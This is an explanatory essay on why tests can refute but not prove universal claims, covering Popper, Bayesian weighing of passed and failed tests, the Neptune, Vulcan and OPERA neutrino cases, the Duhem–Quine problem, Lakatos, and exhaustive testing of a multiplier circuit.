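# Why testing can refute a theory but not prove it, and how much confidence surviving tests gives

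## Universal claims, counterexamples and passed tests

People test a theory by working out what it implies for a particular case and then checking that case. Physicists test theories this way, engineers test circuits and programs, and mathematicians try conjectures on one number after another. One genuine counterexample refutes a claim about all cases, but favourable cases, however many, don't prove it unless they are all the cases there are. Karl Popper (1959) based an account of science on this asymmetry in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, first published in German in 1934. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra later made the same point about programs, that testing can show that a program has faults but never that it has none.

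The theories in question are universal claims, which are statements about every member of a class. Examples include "All swans are white", "This program gives the right output on every input", and Newton's law of gravitation, which covers every pair of bodies at every place and time. A counterexample is a single case that contradicts the claim, such as a black swan or an input that gives the wrong output.

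### A valid inference and an invalid one

If all swans are white, the next swan to land on the lake will be white. Suppose it is black. Then not all swans are white. Logicians call this form of argument modus tollens. It is valid, which means that its conclusion cannot be false if its premises are true. If the conclusion here were false, all swans would be white, including the one on the lake, but that one is black.

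If the next swan is white, that does not prove that all swans are white. To conclude that the theory is true because it implied a white swan and a white swan appeared is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. An argument is invalid if its premises could be true while its conclusion is false, and this was actually the case with swans. Europeans saw only white swans for centuries while black ones lived in Australia. A longer record would not have made the argument valid, since even ten thousand white swans in Europe are compatible with black swans elsewhere.

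Popper reasons that if a prediction *p* follows from *t*, and *p* is false, then we can validly conclude that *t* is false. Here *t* includes both the theory and the particular conditions used to derive the prediction, so a failed prediction shows only that the theory or at least one of those conditions is false.

Popper states the asymmetry in the sixth section of the book, where he writes that universal statements are "never derivable from singular statements, but can be contradicted by singular statements". A singular statement reports a particular fact, such as that there was a black swan on a certain lake on a certain day. On Popper's account, modus tollens is the only strictly deductive way to reason from singular statements to universal ones, and it can show only that a universal statement is false.

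The invalid argument from many white swans to all swans would become valid with an extra premise, such as that whatever holds of many observed members of a class holds of them all. Popper, following David Hume, objected that this principle of induction is itself a universal claim about the world, which logic alone cannot establish. Supporting it by its past success requires a further principle of induction, and so on without end. In Popper's view, concluding only that all swans are probably white does not help, because that inference also needs a principle to justify it. He therefore held that passing a test gives a theory provisional support, or corroboration, but does not establish that it is true or even probable. Many philosophers and statisticians disagree with him about probability.

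### Claims that something exists

To deny a universal claim is to make an existential claim, a claim that something exists. "Not all swans are white" means "there is a swan that is not white". A universal claim, in turn, denies that something exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* states that "All As are X" is equivalent to "No A is not-X". Popper rewrites laws of nature as prohibitions of this kind. The conservation of energy becomes the claim that there is no perpetual motion machine, and one such machine would refute it.

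The asymmetry reverses for existential claims. Finding one black swan proves that black swans exist, but failing to find one, however long the search, does not prove that there are none. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* notes that failing to see a unicorn in a particular place does not establish that nobody could see one somewhere else. Nobody can search the whole world, past and future included, and Popper points out that this is why we can neither disprove "there is a unicorn" nor prove "all swans are white".

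The same pattern holds for programs. A fault is a defect in a program, and a failure is a wrong result that the fault produces on some input. "This program has a fault" is an existential claim, and one failure verifies it. "This program has no fault" is a universal claim, at least in the sense that matters to a user, which is that no input leads to a failure. The same failure refutes it, while correct outputs leave both claims undecided. Popper accordingly grants that the logic itself is symmetrical. The asymmetry comes from the evidence, because observation yields singular statements, which can verify an existential claim or refute a universal one but cannot do the reverse.

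No test can refute a bare claim that something exists somewhere, so Popper counts such claims as non-empirical. Physics contains many claims of this kind, which is an obvious objection to his view. Popper replies that an existential claim becomes testable when it is joined to a universal theory that gives it detail. The periodic table implied that there was an element with atomic number 72, but according to Popper, every attempt to find it failed until Niels Bohr deduced several of its properties from a theory of the atom. Chemists then knew what to look for, and they found hafnium.

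### Finite classes

Some universal claims can be proved by inspection. Popper compares the claim that the energy of a harmonic oscillator (anything that swings or vibrates like an ideal spring) never falls below a certain minimum with the claim that no human being now living is taller than, say, eight feet. The first covers all places and times, but the second covers a finite class, so a patient team could prove it by measuring everyone. This is possible because the second claim is only shorthand for a long list: this person is no taller than eight feet, this one is no taller than eight feet, and so on.

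One of Popper's notes gives a mathematical example of a universal claim that can be checked completely: apart from 11, 13, 17 and 19, every whole number between 10 and 20 is divisible by some smaller number other than 1. That leaves 12, 14, 15, 16 and 18. All of these are even except 15, which is three times five, so the claim is true.

Proving a universal claim by checking every case requires a complete list of cases and a reliable check of each one. If a team has measured everyone alive except one person, the claim that no living person exceeds a certain height is still unproved, because the person they missed may exceed it. This method cannot prove "all swans are white", even in principle, because the claim includes swans that have not yet hatched.

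### Claims that combine "every" with "some"

Observation can neither prove nor refute some claims. *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (Amara, Foughali and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "every request is eventually followed by a grant". The example comes from runtime verification, in which a small program called a monitor watches a running system and reports whether it meets a requirement. Even after a thousand requests and a thousand grants, the monitor cannot report success, because the claim covers every request and the next one may never be granted. If that request has already waited a year, the monitor still cannot report a violation, because "eventually" sets no deadline and the grant may come tomorrow.

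In *Time for Timed Monitorability*, Grosen, Kauffman and colleagues classify requirements by the verdicts that a finite stretch of behaviour can justify. A verdict is conclusive only if no possible continuation could overturn it. "There is no request during the first second" gets a conclusive yes if the first second passes without a request, because the claim covers a finite class that has then been fully checked. "After any request, there are no requests for at least one second" gets a conclusive no if two requests arrive half a second apart, but it can never get a conclusive yes. "Every request is eventually granted" can get neither verdict, and the researchers call monitoring it futile.

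A deadline makes the claim refutable again. Alongside the open-ended requirement, Amara and colleagues give a version in which a grant must follow within five time units. A request that has waited six units is a counterexample to that version. Popper had made the same point in a note to the English edition, after critics took him to hold that all claims of the form "for every *x* there is a *y*" are untestable. Such a claim escapes refutation only if the *y* may come arbitrarily late. "Whenever a penny lands heads, the very next toss lands tails" has the same form and is easy to refute, since two heads in a row are a counterexample.

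A theorem from computer science shows that every requirement on an endless run of a system combines a safety requirement and a liveness requirement. If a run violates a safety requirement, the violation always shows after finitely many steps. A liveness requirement can't be violated by any finite run, because every finite run has some continuation that meets it. A finite observation can therefore refute only the safety part of a requirement. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) gives a new, computer-checked proof of the theorem.

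These limits apply to watching a system from outside. Someone who reads the program may be able to show that it answers each request before accepting another. Amara and colleagues note that algorithms can check the open-ended request property against a model of the system.

Popper came upon these mixed claims while analysing probability. If a coin is fair, for example, heads will turn up again at some point after every toss, but there is no limit on how long that may take. No finite series of tosses can therefore contradict the hypothesis that the coin is fair. Even twenty heads in a row are possible, with a probability of about one in a million, yet anyone would stop believing the coin was fair long before the twentieth head. Deductive logic has no rule for disregarding extreme improbabilities, so Popper has to treat disregarding them as a methodological rule that scientists decide to adopt.

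### How much one result is worth

The usual tool for evidence that falls short of proof or refutation is Bayes' theorem. It takes the probability of a claim before a piece of evidence (the prior probability) to its probability afterwards (the posterior). It is simplest in terms of odds: a probability of 0.8 is odds of 4 to 1. For a claim *T* and evidence *E*, the theorem reads

P(*T* given *E*) = P(*E* given *T*) × P(*T*) / P(*E*).

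Writing the same line for "not *T*" and dividing one by the other removes P(*E*) and leaves

posterior odds = prior odds × P(*E* given *T*) / P(*E* given not *T*).

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Evidence supports the claim if this ratio is above 1 and counts against it if the ratio is below 1.

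Suppose a true theory passes a certain test with probability 0.999, which allows for a broken instrument or a recording error. Suppose a false theory passes with probability 0.9, because much of what it implies is correct, just as a faulty program gives the right output on most inputs. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.999/0.9, so it multiplies the odds that the theory is true by 1.11. A failure has a ratio of 0.001/0.1, so it divides them by 100. From even odds, one pass raises the probability of the theory from 0.5 to 0.526, and one failure lowers it to just under 0.01. About 44 passes are needed to offset one failure, since 1.11 to the power of 44 is just under 100. After 44 passes, a theory that started at even odds has a probability of about 0.99, and a failure on the next test returns it to about 0.5.

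The calculation assumes that each test has an independent one-in-ten chance of refuting a false theory. Running a program repeatedly on the same input does not meet that condition, so forty-four such runs provide little more evidence than one.

If a false theory passes with probability 0.01 instead of 0.9, a pass multiplies the odds that the theory is true by about 100. A failure still changes the odds more, dividing them by about 1,000, so one and a half passes would offset it. This ratio depends on how likely a true theory and a false theory each are to pass.

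| Chance that a true theory passes | Chance that a false theory passes | A pass multiplies the odds by | A failure divides the odds by | Passes that offset one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.9 | 1.11 | 100 | 44 |
| 0.999 | 0.5 | 2 | 500 | 9 |
| 0.999 | 0.01 | 100 | 990 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 100 | 1.11 | 0.02 |

In the bottom row the imbalance is reversed, and one pass outweighs about 44 failures. These figures would suit an existential claim, such as a birdwatcher's claim that a bittern, a shy marsh bird, lives in a certain reed bed. A visitor would see the bittern on one visit in ten if it lives there, and would mistake something else for it on one visit in a thousand if it does not.

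Deductive logic covers the extreme cases of the same arithmetic. If a true theory is certain to pass a test, a failure has a likelihood ratio of zero and reduces any odds to zero, which is modus tollens. If a false theory is certain to fail, a pass proves the theory. Error-free tests can provide such a proof when they cover every member of a finite class, but no finite set of tests can do so for a claim about an unlimited class, however well designed they are. The weight of a pass relative to a failure, though, varies from one test to another.

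Bergstra (2012), in *About Instruction Sequence Testing*, uses probability to argue against the slogan that testing may reveal faults but not their absence. Bergstra argues that a test run is a physical measurement, so it carries some uncertainty and its conclusion is only probable. But the probabilities of the presence and absence of faults are "functionally related", because the probability that a program has no fault is one minus the probability that it has one. Evidence about either is therefore evidence about the other. Bergstra concludes that the slogan makes sense only as a claim about certainty.

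The premise is correct, so a passed test is evidence that faults are absent. In the first example, starting from even odds, a tester should expect a pass about 95 per cent of the time and a failure about 5 per cent. The probability that the program is right goes up by 0.026 after a pass and down by 0.49 after a failure, and when each change is weighted by how often it occurs, the two cancel exactly. If passes did nothing to raise the probability, failures could do nothing to lower it. Although there is only one number, it rises in small, frequent steps and falls in large, rare ones. As a remark about the weight of evidence, the slogan is fair for tests that a faulty program usually passes, but poor for tests that a faulty program passes one time in a hundred.

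Bergstra also doubts that one failed test makes it certain that the program has a fault, because some other component of the system may have caused the wrong output. Bergstra adds that identifying a fault requires having a remedy for it, and testers seldom have a theory of the program exact enough to guarantee that a given change would cure the problem. Whoever repairs the program needs a remedy, but the claim that the program is right on every input can be false before anyone knows which line to change. The doubt about other components is reasonable, and the 0.001 in the example already allows for it. A tester can also reduce that doubt by repeating the test on another machine. A temporary hardware error that spoiled the first result has only about one chance in a thousand of recurring on the second machine, whereas a fault in the program will normally produce the same wrong output on both.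 Two matching failures on separate machines therefore divide the odds that the program is right by about 100,000, instead of the 100 for a single failure.

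## Uranus, Mercury and the neutrinos of 2011: what a failed prediction refutes

A prediction in physics depends on the theory under test and on auxiliary assumptions, such as where the bodies are, that nothing else is pulling on them, and that the instruments work. If the prediction fails, the theory or any of the assumptions may be wrong. A programmer who suspects the computer can run the program again on another one, but scientists often find it harder to rule out other causes of a failure. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's theory of gravitation and found a new planet. Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, but astronomers found no new planet to explain it, and Newton's theory had to be replaced. In 2011, neutrinos seemed to travel faster than light because a cable was badly connected.

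### Uranus and Neptune

After William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781, astronomers found 17 older records of it, the earliest from 1690, by observers who had mistaken it for a star. No orbit fitted both the old positions and the new ones. By the 1840s Uranus was 50 to 100 arcseconds from its calculated place, as Krajnović recounts in *The contrivance of Neptune* (2016). An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree, and the full moon is about 1,800 arcseconds wide. The discrepancy was small but larger than the errors of the observations.

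Astronomers considered most of the possible causes of the discrepancy. Alexis Bouvard, who had compiled the tables of Uranus's motion, blamed the old observations, but new observations soon departed from the tables too. A collision with a comet could have changed the orbit only once, but the discrepancy kept changing. Neither a resisting medium in space nor a massive moon of Uranus fitted the data. The remaining possibilities were that Newton's law failed at great distances from the Sun or that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus.

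The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier would consider changing the law of gravitation only after every other cause had proved inadequate. *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune* (2017) quotes him as saying that people had doubted the law before over unexplained motions, and closer study had always confirmed it. Le Verrier recalculated the pull of Jupiter and Saturn and reworked the old observations, which reduced the discrepancy but didn't remove it. He then calculated where an unknown planet would have to be to explain what remained. He assumed it was about twice as far from the Sun as Uranus, following the Titius–Bode rule, a numerical pattern in the distances of the known planets.

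Le Verrier's first published position, in June 1846, had an estimated error of about 10 degrees. He refined it in August and wrote to Johann Galle at the Berlin Observatory. On 23 September, the day the letter arrived, Galle and a student, Heinrich d'Arrest, compared the sky with a new star chart and found an object that was not on it. It was less than a degree from the predicted position. Le Verrier put the difference at 52 arcminutes (sixtieths of a degree), while the positions Krajnović gives differ by 59. By the next night the object had moved, as a planet would.

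Le Verrier predicted Neptune's position much more accurately than its orbit. He put its mean distance from the Sun at 36.15 times the Earth's and said it must lie between 35.04 and 37.90, but it is 30.11. He allowed a period of 207 to 233 years, and the real one is 165. His estimate of its mass was about twice the true value. The American mathematician Benjamin Peirce called the discovery "a happy accident" and at first denied that Neptune had disturbed Uranus. He changed his mind after calculating Neptune's mass from the orbit of its moon Triton. Krajnović argues that the discovery was not just luck, because the calculated orbit, though wrong as a whole, ran close to the real one around the time of the discovery. Still, Le Verrier derived a successful prediction from a false assumption about distance, so the success did not verify everything he had used to derive it.

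### Mercury and Vulcan

According to *The Planet Nine Hypothesis* (2019), Neptune is still the only planet in the solar system discovered from its effect on the motion of other bodies. Le Verrier tried to repeat the achievement with Mercury. Mercury's perihelion, the point of its orbit nearest the Sun, slowly moves around the Sun. In Newtonian theory, the pull of the other planets accounts for about 530 arcseconds of this motion per century, but the perihelion moves about 43 arcseconds more. This excess takes more than 8,000 years to reach one degree. Le Verrier's figure in 1859 was 38 arcseconds. In 1915 Albert Einstein quoted the astronomers' value as 45, give or take 5, so the discrepancy was about nine times its stated error.

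Le Verrier proposed that a planet or a belt of smaller bodies lay inside Mercury's orbit. In 1859 a French amateur astronomer, Edmond Lescarbault, reported seeing such a planet, and the press named it Vulcan, but Krajnović notes that nobody ever saw it again. *The History of Astrometry* (2012) relates that Le Verrier died in 1877 still convinced he had detected a second planet.

Others tried changing the law. In 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall suggested that gravity might weaken with distance raised to the power 2.00000016 instead of exactly 2. If the power is 2 + *d*, for a very small *d*, the perihelion of a nearly circular orbit advances by about 180*d* degrees in each revolution. Mercury makes 415 revolutions in a century, and 180 × 0.00000016 × 415 degrees is 43 arcseconds. But the Moon makes 1,337 revolutions in a century, so the same law would shift the nearest point of its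 orbit by a further 139 arcseconds per century. Ernest Brown's calculations of the Moon's motion ruled this out in 1903.

In 1915, Einstein's general relativity gave 43 arcseconds without any constant adjusted to produce that number. The theory explained the discrepancy, so physicists no longer needed Vulcan.

So astronomers had known of the anomaly for 56 years without giving up Newton's theory. This was reasonable, because in 1859 the evidence about Mercury looked much like the earlier evidence about Uranus, and an unseen planet was an equally testable explanation for both. The size of the discrepancy did not show that Newton's law was wrong in Mercury's case.

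### The neutrinos that seemed to outrun light

Neutrinos are particles that pass through rock almost unhindered. The OPERA experiment, at the underground Gran Sasso Laboratory in Italy, detected neutrinos sent 730 kilometres through the Earth from CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. In September 2011, after recording more than 15,000 neutrinos, the OPERA collaboration announced that the particles appeared to travel about 20 parts per million faster than light. This contradicted Einstein's special theory of relativity.

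Light would take about 2.4 milliseconds to cover the distance. The collaboration first reported that the neutrinos arrived 60.7 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) sooner than that, with a statistical error of 6.9 nanoseconds and a systematic error of 7.4. The statistical error comes from the limited number of neutrinos, and the systematic error from the known uncertainties of the equipment. Combined, they come to about 10 nanoseconds, a sixth of the effect. If errors follow the usual bell curve, chance produces a deviation this large about twice in a billion trials. That probability accounts only for the sources of error the team had included, which did not include a loose cable.

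Neutrinos from a supernova seen in 1987 were already evidence against so large an effect, because their speed had matched that of light to within two parts per billion. If they had travelled 20 parts per million faster than light, they would have arrived more than three years before the light did. But they had less than a thousandth of the energy of CERN's neutrinos, so the comparison needed its own auxiliary assumption, that a neutrino's speed does not rise sharply with its energy.

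The team first suspected its statistical method. CERN had produced the neutrinos from bursts of protons lasting 10.5 microseconds, far longer than the time by which the neutrinos seemed early. The team therefore couldn't tell when any one neutrino had started, and instead compared the pattern of arrivals with the pattern of protons in the bursts. In the autumn CERN sent pulses only three nanoseconds long, which let the team match each of some 20 neutrinos to its own pulse. These neutrinos also seemed to arrive early. The repeat ruled out the statistical method as the cause, but it used the same clock and the same cable.

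The team found the cause that winter. The corrected version of *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011) describes an optical fibre 8.3 kilometres long that carried a time signal from the surface to the underground clock. In December 2011 the team measured the fibre's delay again and found it 73.2 nanoseconds longer than in 2006 and 2007. A badly connected cable was letting too little light through, so the electronics at the end of the fibre responded late. The underground clock was therefore behind, and the recorded arrival times of the neutrinos were too early. When technicians restored the connection, the delay returned to its old value. The clock also ran fast by 0.124 parts per million, which made some arrivals seem up to 74 nanoseconds too late and partly hid the first fault.

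Cosmic rays showed that the cable had been loose throughout the 2009–2011 neutrino measurements. Muons, particles from cosmic-ray showers, sometimes cross the laboratory almost horizontally, passing through OPERA and then through another detector, LVD, about 160 metres away. The difference between the two detectors' recorded times changed abruptly in August 2008 and changed back in December 2011. The shift was 73 nanoseconds, with an error of 9, which matched the delay caused by the loose cable.

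With both faults corrected, the neutrinos arrived 6.5 nanoseconds earlier than light would have, with a statistical error of 7.4 nanoseconds and a systematic error of about 8, so the result was consistent with the speed of light. ICARUS, another experiment at Gran Sasso with its own timing system, had already found seven neutrinos travelling at light speed. In June 2012 CERN reported that all four Gran Sasso experiments that had timed the beam, including OPERA, had results consistent with light speed.

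### Duhem and Quine

The French physicist Pierre Duhem had described the general problem in 1906, in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory*. Duhem argued that physicists never test a hypothesis alone, because they derive each prediction from a group of hypotheses, including the theories behind their instruments. If a theory *T* and auxiliary assumptions *A*₁, *A*₂ and so on together imply a prediction *p*, and *p* is false, then by modus tollens at least one of them is false, but modus tollens doesn't show which. Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to diagnose a patient from symptoms of the whole body and can't examine each part separately, as a watchmaker can by taking a stopped watch apart.

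Duhem also denied that an experiment could decide between two theories by refuting one of them, because the true theory may be a third that nobody has thought of. Popper answers that this objection works only against treating the experiment as proof of the surviving theory. The objection leaves open whether the experiment can refute the other theory, but Duhem's main argument applies to that question too, since the other theory also needs auxiliary assumptions. Duhem thought that physicists could not decide by logic what to change and had to use "good sense".

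In "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951), the American philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine extended Duhem's argument from physics to all knowledge, including mathematics and logic. Quine held that we can keep any statement, whatever we observe, if we change enough of our other beliefs, and that no statement is safe from revision. His examples include dismissing an unwelcome observation as a hallucination and changing a law of logic to simplify quantum mechanics.

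Quine's claim is stronger than Duhem's, which follows from modus tollens alone. Quine adds that some other set of beliefs will always save the favoured statement. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum objected in 1960 that logic does not guarantee a set that would explain the result, and the three cases support his objection. Each rescue had consequences elsewhere. Hall's new exponent gave the wrong motion for the Moon, and anyone who still believed in OPERA's fast neutrinos in 2012 would have had to explain away the fibre measurements, the muons and the results from ICARUS. We can keep any belief if we are willing to call every conflicting result a mistake, but that gives no reason to think the belief is true.

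### Popper's replies

Popper accepts Duhem's main argument. In a note he adds that scientists often have to guess which part to change, and that the part to give up may be an assumption nobody thought of questioning. His example is the assumption that all observers agree about whether two events happen at the same time, which Einstein discovered can be false when the observers are moving relative to one another. Popper thinks that if scientists add a new hypothesis to a well-tested theory and a prediction that depends on that hypothesis fails, they may reasonably blame the new hypothesis alone.

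In his main reply, Popper separates falsifiability from falsification. Falsifiability is a logical property that a theory has if at least one possible observation report would contradict it, whether or not anyone ever makes such an observation. He calls these reports basic statements. Each describes an observable event of a certain kind at a certain place and time, for example "there is a black swan on this lake today". Falsification is the further step of treating the theory as refuted, and Popper lays down rules for it.

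Under Popper's rule, scientists should reject a theory only when they have found a reproducible effect that contradicts it, and when the low-level hypothesis describing that effect has itself survived tests. A few stray contrary reports are not enough. A family of white ravens in the New York zoo would refute "all ravens are black", because anyone could go and look. OPERA's November measurement reproduced its earlier result, but with the same faulty cable, and repeating a measurement protects only against errors that the repetition does not share. The hypothesis "neutrinos from CERN reach Gran Sasso before light would" then failed when ICARUS tested it with separate equipment, so by Popper's rule relativity was never falsified.

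Basic statements are fallible too. Popper holds that experience may lead scientists to accept one but cannot prove it, since they can always test it further. They stop when they reach a statement that is easy to check and on which they agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that he compares this decision to a jury's verdict, which settles a question of fact under agreed rules, though a court may later overturn it. Scientists can likewise revise their decision to accept a basic statement.

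Popper also held that scientists may save a theory with a new auxiliary hypothesis only if it makes the whole system more testable. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his example of a legitimate rescue was the proposal of a new planet, Neptune, which astronomers could test by looking for it at a predicted position. His example of an illegitimate rescue was Marxism, whose supporters, in his view, explained away failed predictions about capitalism without making new ones. He condemned the Lorentz–FitzGerald contraction, the idea that moving bodies shrink by just enough to hide the Earth's motion in experiments with light, because he thought it had no testable consequences. He later conceded to Grünbaum that this was a mistake, though he still held that the idea was less testable than relativity.

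The Vulcan hypothesis also satisfies this rule, since astronomers could use it to work out where to look, though they found nothing. The rule can therefore distinguish a scientific rescue from an evasive one, but Le Verrier could not have used it to learn which of his two planets existed. Popper's replies don't remove Duhem's problem either. They give scientists a procedure for deciding, and Popper accepts that the decision may be wrong.

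### Lakatos's alternative

Imre Lakatos, a colleague of Popper's at the London School of Economics, thought that this procedure still gave single experiments too much power. In "Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes" (1970), Lakatos imagines a planet that strays from the path Newton's theory predicts. An astronomer proposes that an unseen planet is responsible. Nobody finds one, so the astronomer suggests that a cloud of cosmic dust is hiding it. A satellite finds no cloud, so the astronomer suggests that a magnetic field disturbed the satellite's instruments. Each proposal is testable and fails its test, but nobody ever has to count the failures against Newton's theory.

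The story works because Newton's theory implies a particular path only if nothing else is acting on the planet, which is itself a universal claim and so is hard to establish. Lakatos also pointed out that important theories face known anomalies from the start, and that scientists who dropped a theory at the first anomaly would have none left.

Lakatos therefore proposed to judge a series of theories instead of a single one. He called such a series a research programme. Its supporters agree not to give up its "hard core", such as Newton's laws of motion and gravitation. When predictions fail, they instead adjust a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions around the core. A programme is progressive if its adjustments predict new facts and some of the predictions succeed. It is degenerating if its adjustments only accommodate known results, or if their new predictions keep failing. Scientists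 abandon a hard core when a rival programme explains what the old one explained and successfully predicts more. On this account, no experiment refutes a theory until a better theory is available.

Lakatos's account fits Mercury well. The Newtonian programme succeeded with Neptune and failed with Vulcan, but astronomers gave up its core only after Einstein had offered another. The account's weakness is that it has no time limit. A degenerating programme may recover, and Lakatos admitted that scientists often recognise the turning point only in hindsight. Paul Feyerabend, another philosopher of science, objected that a standard with no time limit forbids nothing. The account also works poorly when a failure is easy to check but nobody has a rival theory. For example, finding a white raven should be enough to reject the claim that all ravens are black, even without a better theory of ravens.

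### Dividing the blame by probability

Bayes' theorem can show how much a failed prediction should lower confidence in a theory and in an auxiliary assumption. Suppose a scientist gives the theory a probability of 0.9 and the assumption a probability of 0.6, and regards the two as independent. Together they rule out a result that then occurs. Suppose too that the result is equally likely whether only the theory is false, only the assumption is false, or both are false.

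| Combination | Probability before the failure | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Theory true, auxiliary true | 0.54 | 0 |
| Theory true, auxiliary false | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| Theory false, auxiliary true | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Both false | 0.04 | 0.09 |

The failure eliminates the first row. The other three add up to 0.46, and dividing each by 0.46 gives the last column. The theory's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.78, while the probability of the auxiliary, which was already in doubt, falls much further, from 0.6 to 0.13. Logic alone establishes only that the theory and the auxiliary are not both true, but it does not follow that all ways of assigning the blame are equally reasonable.

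With these assumptions, the failure multiplies the odds on the theory by the prior probability that the auxiliary is false, here 0.4, and the odds on the auxiliary by the prior probability that the theory is false, here 0.1. If the scientist had been 99 per cent sure of the auxiliary, the theory would fall from 0.9 to 0.08 and the auxiliary only to 0.91. In a case like OPERA's, suppose a physicist gives relativity a probability of 0.9999 and the timing system 0.9. After the anomaly, relativity is still at 0.999 and the timing system has fallen to about 0.001, which is consistent with most physicists' expectation of an error.

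After the failed prediction, confidence in the theory also depends on whether the auxiliary is true. If the scientist in the table checks the auxiliary and finds that it is true, the theory must be false. If the auxiliary is false, confidence in the theory returns to its starting value of 0.9. Relativity recovered in the same way when physicists learned of OPERA's loose cable, because the anomaly was then no longer evidence against Einstein.

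The result depends on the probability assigned to the evidence under each hypothesis, as well as on the priors. Jon Dorling, who applied this method to Duhem's problem in 1979, used the same priors of 0.9 and 0.6 for a nineteenth-century puzzle about the Moon's motion. He judged the observed result much less likely if Newton's theory was false and the auxiliary true. The theory's probability then stayed close to 0.9, while the auxiliary's fell to 0.003.

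A good rival theory has the opposite effect. Suppose the only alternative to the theory gives the observed discrepancy a probability of 0.5 if the auxiliary is true, and the discrepancy has a probability of only 0.01 in the other two surviving cases. With the same priors, the probability of the theory now falls to 0.11 and that of the auxiliary rises to 0.88. Mercury after 1915 is a similar case. The shift of 43 arcseconds did little to support an unspecified alternative to Newton, which could have produced almost any shift, but general relativity predicted that figure. Lakatos was right that a rival can change the significance of an old anomaly. The calculation shows why, but it doesn't imply that every refutation requires a rival.

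Two scientists with different priors can therefore assign the blame differently without either miscalculating. The calculation makes their disagreement explicit and shows which further check would do most to settle it. The priors must come from elsewhere, though, and the calculation covers only the possibilities that someone has written down. A physicist who left a loose cable off the list of possible faults in the timing system would have started out too confident in that system.

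### Failed software tests

Programmers deal with Duhem's problem every day. When a test fails, the fault may be in the program, the test, the specification or the machine. Suppose a program returns 28 as the number of days in February 1900, but the test requires 29. If the specification follows the Gregorian calendar, in which a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400, the program is right and the test is wrong. If the specification requires the same dates as Microsoft Excel, which treats 1900 as a leap year to match the older spreadsheet Lotus 1-2-3, the fault is in the program. If the specification says only that the program must handle leap years, someone has to make it more precise before anyone can tell whether the program or the test is wrong.

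Bergstra observes that testers see only failures and have to infer the faults behind them. He also asks whether, when a program that someone has proved correct gives a wrong result in a test, the result refutes the proof or the system of rules behind it. The hardware may also be at fault, since a proof about a program usually assumes that the machine carries out the program's instructions.

Programmers can take a program apart as a watchmaker takes apart a watch, an advantage Duhem's doctor lacks. They can replace one component at a time, print intermediate results, or recalculate the expected answer by hand. If a test passed last month and fails now, after 1,000 changes to the program, they can run it on the version halfway between. If it fails there, the change responsible is in the first half; otherwise it is in the second. They can then repeat the search in that half. If one change caused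 the failure and the test behaves consistently, ten such runs are enough, because halving 1,000 ten times leaves fewer than one. The search finds the change that altered the result, but whether that change was a mistake depends on the specification, since the old behaviour may have been wrong.

### What remains of the asymmetry

Refutations can be mistaken, which weakens the asymmetry between refuting and proving a theory but doesn't remove it. Suppose each test has a one-in-ten chance of failing if the theory or the test's auxiliary assumption is false, and cannot fail if both are true. Suppose also that each test uses its own apparatus, so a false auxiliary assumption in one is no evidence about those in the others. A failure then counts more heavily against the theory the surer the testers are of the auxiliary assumption.

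| Probability of the auxiliary | A failure divides the theory's odds by | A pass multiplies them by | Passes that offset one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 1.11 | 44 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.10 | 24 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 1.07 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.01 | 9.5 |

As doubt about the auxiliary grows, passes and failures both become weaker evidence, but failures weaken faster. Even in the bottom row, though, one failure outweighs nine passes, because a false theory again passes nine tests out of ten.

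The more important difference is that testers can often remove the serious doubts about a refutation. Many auxiliary assumptions are about equipment, such as whether a cable is properly connected or a clock keeps time, and people can check these one by one or repeat the test with different equipment. No similar set of checks could prove a law that covers every place and time. Refutation is hardest when an auxiliary assumption is itself a sweeping negative, such as "no unseen matter is pulling on Mercury". Astronomers could search for a planet near the Sun, but they could not easily exclude every form the matter might take, and they were still looking when Einstein explained Mercury's orbit without it.

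## Multipliers and dividers: testing some inputs and testing all of them

A circuit that multiplies whole numbers has a finite list of cases, unlike a law of nature, so trying them all could in principle prove it right. Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, considered doing this for a computer at his university in Eindhoven. According to its documentation, the machine had a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers (whole numbers written with 27 binary digits). Each number can take 2²⁷ values, about 134 million, so there are 2⁵⁴ pairs, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁶.

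One multiplication took some tens of microseconds, and Dijkstra put the time for all of them at more than 10,000 years. In a lecture, *On the reliability of programs*, he gave 30,000 years and showed the calculation. At 2¹⁴ (16,384) multiplications a second, the test takes

2⁵⁴ ÷ 2¹⁴ = 2⁴⁰ seconds ≈ 10¹² seconds ≈ 10⁷ days ≈ 30,000 years.

Without the rounding, the total is nearly 35,000 years. The speed in the lecture works out to 61 microseconds per multiplication. At 20 microseconds, the total would be about 11,000 years, so the two figures are compatible.

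### Why every product has to be right

Dijkstra argues that all of the 2⁵⁴ multiplications must be right, even though the machine would carry out almost none of them in its working life, because nobody knows in advance which ones it will have to do. A programmer writes "the product of *x* and *y*" without knowing what *x* and *y* will be, and can reason about the program in those terms only if the multiplier is right for all values. If it were right only for most pairs, the programmer would have to work out which pairs each program might produce.

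The larger a program is, the more reliable each component must be for the whole program to be likely to be right. If a program has *N* components and each is right with probability *p*, Dijkstra estimates the chance that the whole program is right as about *p* to the power *N*. For 1,000 components that are each right with probability 0.999, that chance is only 0.37.

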